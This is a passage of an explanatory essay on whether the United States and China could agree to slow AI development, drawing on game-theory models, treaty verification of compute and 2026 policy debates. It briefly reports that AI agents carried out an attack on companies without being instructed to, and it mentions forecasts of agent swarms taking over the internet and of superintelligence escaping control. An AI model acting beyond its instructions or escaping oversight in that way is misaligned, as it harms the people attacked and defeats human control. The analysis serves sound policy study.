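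Katzke and Futerman reach the stag hunt by another route. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. A rival that believed this might attack the data centres before the system was ready. A leap large enough to overwhelm a great power would also be especially hard to control, and whoever controlled the system would have enormous power at home. They use these payoffs, with A's first:

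| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A state that expects restraint from its rival with probability *p* has an expected payoff of 10*p* from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. Restraint is better if *p* is above one in nine. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, *p* would have to be above one half. Katzke and Futerman conclude that rivals can cooperate without being certain of each other, but they chose the numbers themselves as an illustration. Someone who expects AI to bring a useful but limited military advantage, with little risk of losing control, would choose different ones.

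They also describe a case in which a state would race. An American government sees a 10 per cent chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it builds. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one to 5 per cent would reverse the decision.

Abraham and colleagues at RAND take no position on how large the danger is. In their model, one country is certain to reach AGI first and gets *A*, while the other gets *B* from adopting the technology later. Each chooses either a normal pace or a faster pace that neglects safety. If being first is worth more than the perceived risk, both are likely to speed up. If the risk is greater, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. The reward for speed depends on the gap between *A*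 and *B*, so rivals that could share the benefits would have less reason to race.

### The dispute over pace in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, which resembles the reasoning in a stag hunt.

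The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division. The Decoder reports that another signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response. According to Gold, OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry might have to slow down to give society time to adapt.

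Amodei went further in September. He argued for slowing down because AI was speeding up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had carried out a documented attack on companies without being instructed to. He also forecast that a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies coordinate their pace, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called for legal speed limits but still described stopping AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

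The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that the co-founder wants to slow down without letting China overtake, and to restrict China's access to advanced chips. This is not a proportional reduction, because it aims to keep one side ahead. He said in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk that a country with a two-year lead could spend six months of it on safety. The models partly support him, since a country that is ahead can pause more easily than one that is level with its rival. But restrictions intended to widen the gap also give the other side a reason to hurry.

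President Trump rejected a slowdown the day after the September essay appeared. He said that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, because "whoever wins AI wins", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. Anyone can check whether the United States is ahead by comparing the performance of current models, but "whoever wins AI wins" is a forecast that a lead will be decisive. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with Trump.

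An editorial in China's state-backed Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", NDTV reports. It accused him of trying to hold back Chinese AI and exclude China from global governance. It also acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI, which it said exclusion would increase. The editorial is a sign of official thinking but does not commit the government to anything.

Karpf objects more to who proposed the plan than to its aim. He agrees that commercial competition can lead to the worst outcomes, but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position may benefit from rules that slow everyone down. This is a good reason to let someone else decide the pace of development, but it does not show whether a slower pace would be safer.

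### Critics of the arms-race label

Some scholars think that calling AI competition an arms race is inaccurate and harmful. Paul Scharre, who studies military technology, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military spending on AI was too small to qualify as an arms race. He still worried that governments that believed they were in one would cut corners on testing. His spending figures are now several years old, but his warning about testing does not depend on them.

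Other critics dispute that there is a single finishing line. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American policy to the belief that whoever reaches AGI first will win everything. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy, alliances and skilled workers also matter. He accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. His objection is strongest if AI improves gradually, because AI would then be one source of strength among many.

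Calling AI competition an arms race can also help cause one. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* faults Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma. If American leaders say that AI will give them lasting dominance, China has reason to speed up even if it had no plans to seek dominance itself.

Competition in AI is only partly an arms race. Abraham and colleagues report that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI, so rivalry affects the pace. But Google would still want better AI if every competitor disappeared, because its customers would pay for it. The description best fits the narrower race to superintelligence, where much of the supposed prize is getting there first.

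## Whether rivals could keep an agreement to slow AI development

Rivals that wanted to slow the race to superintelligence would first have to agree on what to cut. Inspectors cannot count intelligence the way they count missiles, so the obvious candidate is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run AI systems. If two countries cut compute by the same percentage, the ratio between them would stay the same, but the leader could still lose its lead, depending on how the follower makes progress.

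### What a proportional cut does to a lead

A country that is behind in AI can do its own research, but it can also copy the leader. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds a model of AI competition on this difference. Copying brings the most progress when the gap is wide, and less and less as the follower catches up. In the simplest version, the follower's speed is

*a* + *δG*

where *a* is the progress it makes each month through its own research, *G* is the gap in capability, and *δ* is the share of the gap that learning from the leader closes each month. If the leader advances at speed *v*, the gap settles where the two speeds are equal, at *G* = (*v* − *a*)/*δ*.

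This simplified illustration uses numbers that are not from Gan's paper. Suppose research adds 10 points of capability a month for the leader and 6 for the follower, and learning closes 20 per cent of the gap each month. The gap settles at 20 points, where research widens it by 4 points a month and learning closes it by the same amount. Suppose also that research speed rises with the square root of compute, as in Gan's main scenario, so a country needs four times the compute to double its research speed. If both countries halve their compute, their research speeds fall to about 7.1 and 4.2 points a month, and the gap shrinks to about 14 points.

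The leader is still two months ahead, but at the new pace two months of progress is 14 points instead of 20. The smaller lead would not hurt a government that only wants to reach superintelligence first, but it might hurt one that relies on better AI to protect its computer networks.

Other rules also change the lead in time. The speeds in this example fit a leader with 100 units of compute and a follower with 36.

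| Limit | Leader's compute | Follower's compute | Gap settles at (points) | Lead (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 36 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Both cut by half | 50 | 18 | 14 | 2.0 |
| Both give up 18 units | 82 | 18 | 24 | 2.7 |
| Common ceiling of 50, follower stays put | 50 | 36 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Common ceiling of 36 | 36 | 36 | 0 | 0 |

A one-time proportional cut in compute would not slow research for long unless the agreement also limited growth. In Gan's scenario, each country's compute doubles every six months, so a country that halved its stock would be back to its original level six months later.

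If both countries stopped all research but the follower kept copying the leader's methods, a 20-point gap between them would shrink to 10 points in about three and a half months. Gan therefore studies a pause that forbids both countries from developing or adopting new methods.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

In that pause, both countries stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. The pause begins when the leader's AI can automate machine learning engineering and the follower is six months behind. If only the leader paused, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because 81 per cent of its progress at the start comes from learning from the leader, and this learning slows as the gap closes.

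Some ways of slowing down unilaterally would make a catastrophe more likely. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader slows down whenever its own monthly risk reaches a ceiling. The chance of a catastrophe in either country then rises from 80 per cent to 97 per cent, because the follower nearly catches up when both have dangerous systems.

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but either could attempt a breakout by secretly resuming research. The leader's response window, here the time from the start of the follower's breakout until the follower catches up, shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. After 24 months, each has 16 times as much compute as at the start, so a secret programme begun at that point would progress much faster than one begun at the start.

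| Months since the pause began | Time the follower needs to catch up (months) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 |

If speeds are constant and the leader has stopped, the follower catches up in ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ* months. For the illustrative gap of 20 points, that is 2.6 months, or 1.9 months if the follower has doubled its compute and 3.3 months if it has halved it. A pause with a proportional cut in compute would therefore give the leader more time to respond than a pause alone.

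### What each side would pay for monitoring

Gan then uses a game to ask whether both countries would sign and keep such an agreement. In the table, higher numbers are better, and the leader's payoff comes first.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, and both keep advancing their AI. With monitoring, a country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival notices too late, but only 1.0 if the rival notices in time and resumes its own research. Each country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement, so cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely detection is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 per cent.

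Suppose monitoring detects a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month. The chance of detection within *w* months is then 1 − e^(−*mw*), which reaches 32 per cent when *mw* is about 0.38. Reaching that chance within 12 months requires a rate of 0.032 a month, and reaching it within six months requires twice that rate.

Monitoring at a rate of *m* a month costs each country 27*m*. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will pay for a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.056 a month. That rate deters cheating only while the window is at least 6.9 months long. In the main example, the follower's catch-up time drops below 6.9 months after month 18.9, and from then on enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

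| Change to the main example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A response takes two months to organise | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Matching safety research helps because it makes cooperation less dangerous and so more valuable. If monitoring takes few resources, cooperation lasts almost to the end of the planned 36-month pause. A rival that started cheating after month 31.8 could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

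### How far to trust the dates

The mechanism is more convincing than the dates. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring himself, and took the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, a research group whose plan for a pause he wanted to test. He presents the dates as results of these inputs, not as estimates of how long a treaty would last. The paper is a single preprint, and nobody can yet compare it with a real pause.

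Even at the lowest rate of monitoring that makes cheating unprofitable in the game, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would take a rate of 0.19 a month and lower each country's payoff by about 5.2, more than three times what cooperation is worth to it. A government that feared a reckless rival could therefore get little protection from any level of monitoring worth adopting.

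However, a successful breakout might achieve less than the payoffs imply. A follower that overtook the paused leader would have nobody left to copy, and in the main scenario the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first. The breakout is a disaster for the leader only if the follower can use a temporary advantage to do something decisive.

The result also depends on how much danger governments see. In the main example, one country's secret advance carries a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. If both governments put that chance above 34 per cent, each would do better by keeping the agreement than by cheating, and the game would become a stag hunt, as it does for Roussel and colleagues when the harm from catastrophe is great enough. But seeing more danger can also weaken the threat that enforces the agreement. When Gan uses his scenario's own figure of 80 per cent for the danger of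 a race, the leader at first prefers to stay paused even if it catches the follower cheating. Safety research gradually makes a race less deadly and the threat believable, but cooperation is then possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

The benefits of a pause are just as uncertain, because they depend on whether the first country to finish developing its AI can also end the danger from the other's. If it can, a mutual pause of 24 months reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80 per cent to 7 per cent. Otherwise, the chance falls only from 99 per cent to 79 per cent.

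### What inspectors could check

In the game, the cost of monitoring determines whether the agreement can begin, so it matters greatly how easily inspectors could find secret AI research. The largest data centres are hard to hide. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, cost about $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households. If trends continued, the largest one in June 2030 would have 2 million chips and need 9,000 megawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. A secret project a thirtieth of that size would still need as much power as Colossus, though it could spread its chips over many smaller sites.

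Individual chips are much easier to hide. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip from the American company Nvidia. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the computing power in China.

Uncertainty of this size would distort a proportional cut. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories. If it declared only these and scrapped half of them, it would still have 1.26 million of its original 1.86 million, including the smuggled chips, a cut of 32 per cent instead of 50. The Chinese government could under-declare by mistake if it did not know where all the smuggled chips were.

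Negotiators would also need to agree on how to compare different chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that H100-equivalents measure only a chip's peak speed, not the memory and software that also affect its usefulness. The naval negotiators of 1922 had a similar problem and settled for comparing ships by tonnage.

Auditors inside a declared data centre could compare the owner's list of training runs with the centre's electricity use and the hours its chips were busy. They would need enough access to tell training from serving customers, since the same chips do both. That access could expose valuable models and show an enemy where to attack, which is the conflict between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

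*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, treats this conflict as one of the main challenges. Another is the difficulty of proving a negative. A country can show inspectors its data centres, but it is much harder to prove that it has no others. The report still considers verification potentially workable, and it covers human inspectors and controls on an AI project's staff as well as checks on machines. A secret project needs skilled researchers, some of whom might reveal it.

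Better algorithms are harder to detect than chips. Discovering one may take only a few people and some small experiments, which satellites would not reveal. If researchers find a way to train the same model with half the compute, a country that has halved its compute can train the same models as before. A limit on compute therefore becomes weaker over time unless the parties lower it or also slow down research on algorithms.

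### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published a detailed proposal for an agreement to slow AI development in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that its six authors include Thomas Larsen and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who both worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario that Vice President JD Vance read. The authors call the new scenario Plan A because it describes what they think governments should do and is not a forecast.

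In Plan A the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They let AI improve under joint rules until it matches the best human experts in 2035, then pause for five years. Each country declares its compute, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Companies may train models only in audited data centres and must make their research public. Even with this slowdown, only 8 per cent of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

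In the main example of Gan's game, cooperation lasts less than 20 months, well short of five years. Plan A would need cheaper monitoring, matched safety research or slower growth in compute for cooperation to last longer.

The plan's defenders think a secret project would probably fail. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that such a project would have about a thirtieth of the compute the leading laboratories had before the deal, even if the cheat had skilfully diverted chips in advance. It would also struggle to use the best legal AI systems for research without anyone noticing. A passage quoted on the AI Futures Project's blog puts the chance of success below 10 per cent.

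A project with a thirtieth of the compute may still make substantial progress. If research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, the project would move at almost a fifth of the laboratories' old pace and make about 11 months of ordinary progress in five years. That could be enough to overtake a paused rival that was six months ahead. The estimate of under 10 per cent therefore depends heavily on inspectors finding the project before then.

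A reader of the blog objected that China might sign the agreement and cheat even if it expected its secret project to fail, because the agreement would slow America down. But China's declared companies would have to slow down too, so China would gain only if the agreement narrowed the gap between the two countries.

In the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, readers disagreed about whether Plan A does enough to control algorithms. One wanted criminal penalties for spreading new AI methods, because a sufficiently efficient one might produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Others replied that the plan does try to slow such research and that most progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of compute. One of them also asked what would happen if American and Chinese officials both learned of a very efficient method that the public did not know. Each government could then run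 it in secret, so counting chips would no longer reassure either of them.

If research is public, neither country can surprise the other with a discovery made in a declared laboratory. But public research also helps the follower, any secret project and countries outside the agreement learn faster. Under Gan's law of progress, faster learning shortens the time a follower needs to catch up, so openness shortens the response window even though it helps inspectors.

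Supporters describe the plan as "trustless", meaning that neither side could cheat even if it wanted to. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that each side would still have to trust the other's declared baseline, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes. The plan aims to cover about 99 per cent of the world's AI compute, but by its own account many of the necessary systems do not exist yet, and some of the core work has not begun or is behind schedule. Friedman also doubts that either state would keep accepting the agreement as its leaders, technology and relative power changed. The naval treaties ended because states stopped accepting them under such changes, which better inspection would not have prevented.

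Others objected that tracking every AI chip would amount to a global surveillance state. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects the comparison because the rules would apply to specialised chips, most of which belong to large companies, and so need not involve watching ordinary people. The rules would still give governments much more power over those companies, which some critics oppose in itself.

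### Deterring a breakout by sabotage

A state that discovers its rival breaking the agreement could attack the rival's data centres instead of restarting its own research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), an AI safety researcher and two technology executives, call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that tried aggressively to dominate the others through AI would face sabotage before it succeeded. This threat could restrain rivals even without a treaty.

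An attack on data centres may be feasible. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report which found that relatively cheap attacks could put leading American data centres out of action for months. According to the report, the same would probably be true of the most advanced ones then under construction.

Gan's game does not include sabotage, but his payoffs indicate how much the threat of it could help. Suppose a side that cheats and is detected in time gets 0 instead of 1.0, because its rival wrecks its data centres. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating would then fall from 32 per cent to 22 per cent. The shortest workable window would fall from 6.9 months to 4.4, and cooperation could last until about month 30 instead of month 18.9.

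This assumes that the rival would carry out the attack. Restarting its own research is worth 1.0 to the rival, so sabotage must be worth at least that much after allowing for retaliation. Attacking a nuclear power is a serious gamble. The threat of a cyber attack that delays a training run by a few weeks may be believable but weak. A missile strike on a data centre would do more damage but could start a war.

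States would also struggle to decide what should trigger an attack. They can detect a nuclear test, but AI improves gradually, and a data centre can switch from serving customers to training a more capable model within a day. If the threshold is vague, a state might attack a rival that was keeping to the agreement, or wait too long because it was unsure. The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on what counts as a breakout, but that would require them to negotiate much of a treaty.

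The threat of sabotage can also make an agreement harder to verify, because a government that expects attacks has reason to bury, scatter or hide its data centres. Sabotage may therefore work better as a last resort for enforcing an agreement than as a substitute for one.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where China complained about American restrictions on its AI industry. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he and Trump agreed on a channel for communicating about AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, citing China's official account, reports that they also agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November.

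The channel is for emergencies. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the talks could also cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. China welcomes the dialogue but wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI.

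In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (HeadTopics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). Shared tests would be useful for a later agreement, because the parties would need a common way to tell when a model had exceeded an agreed limit.

Meanwhile, on 16 November, the United States tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres in third countries. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. In Gan's model, restrictions that slow the follower's research give the leader more time to respond, which makes a pause easier to enforce. But they also give China less reason to accept an agreement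 that would hold it at its present position.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. In the more general Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions a way to check compliance, and it is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place separately from this meeting.

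Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. So far they have not agreed to limit compute, declare data centres or slow down research. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the present relationship allows, VOA reports. He thinks the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.
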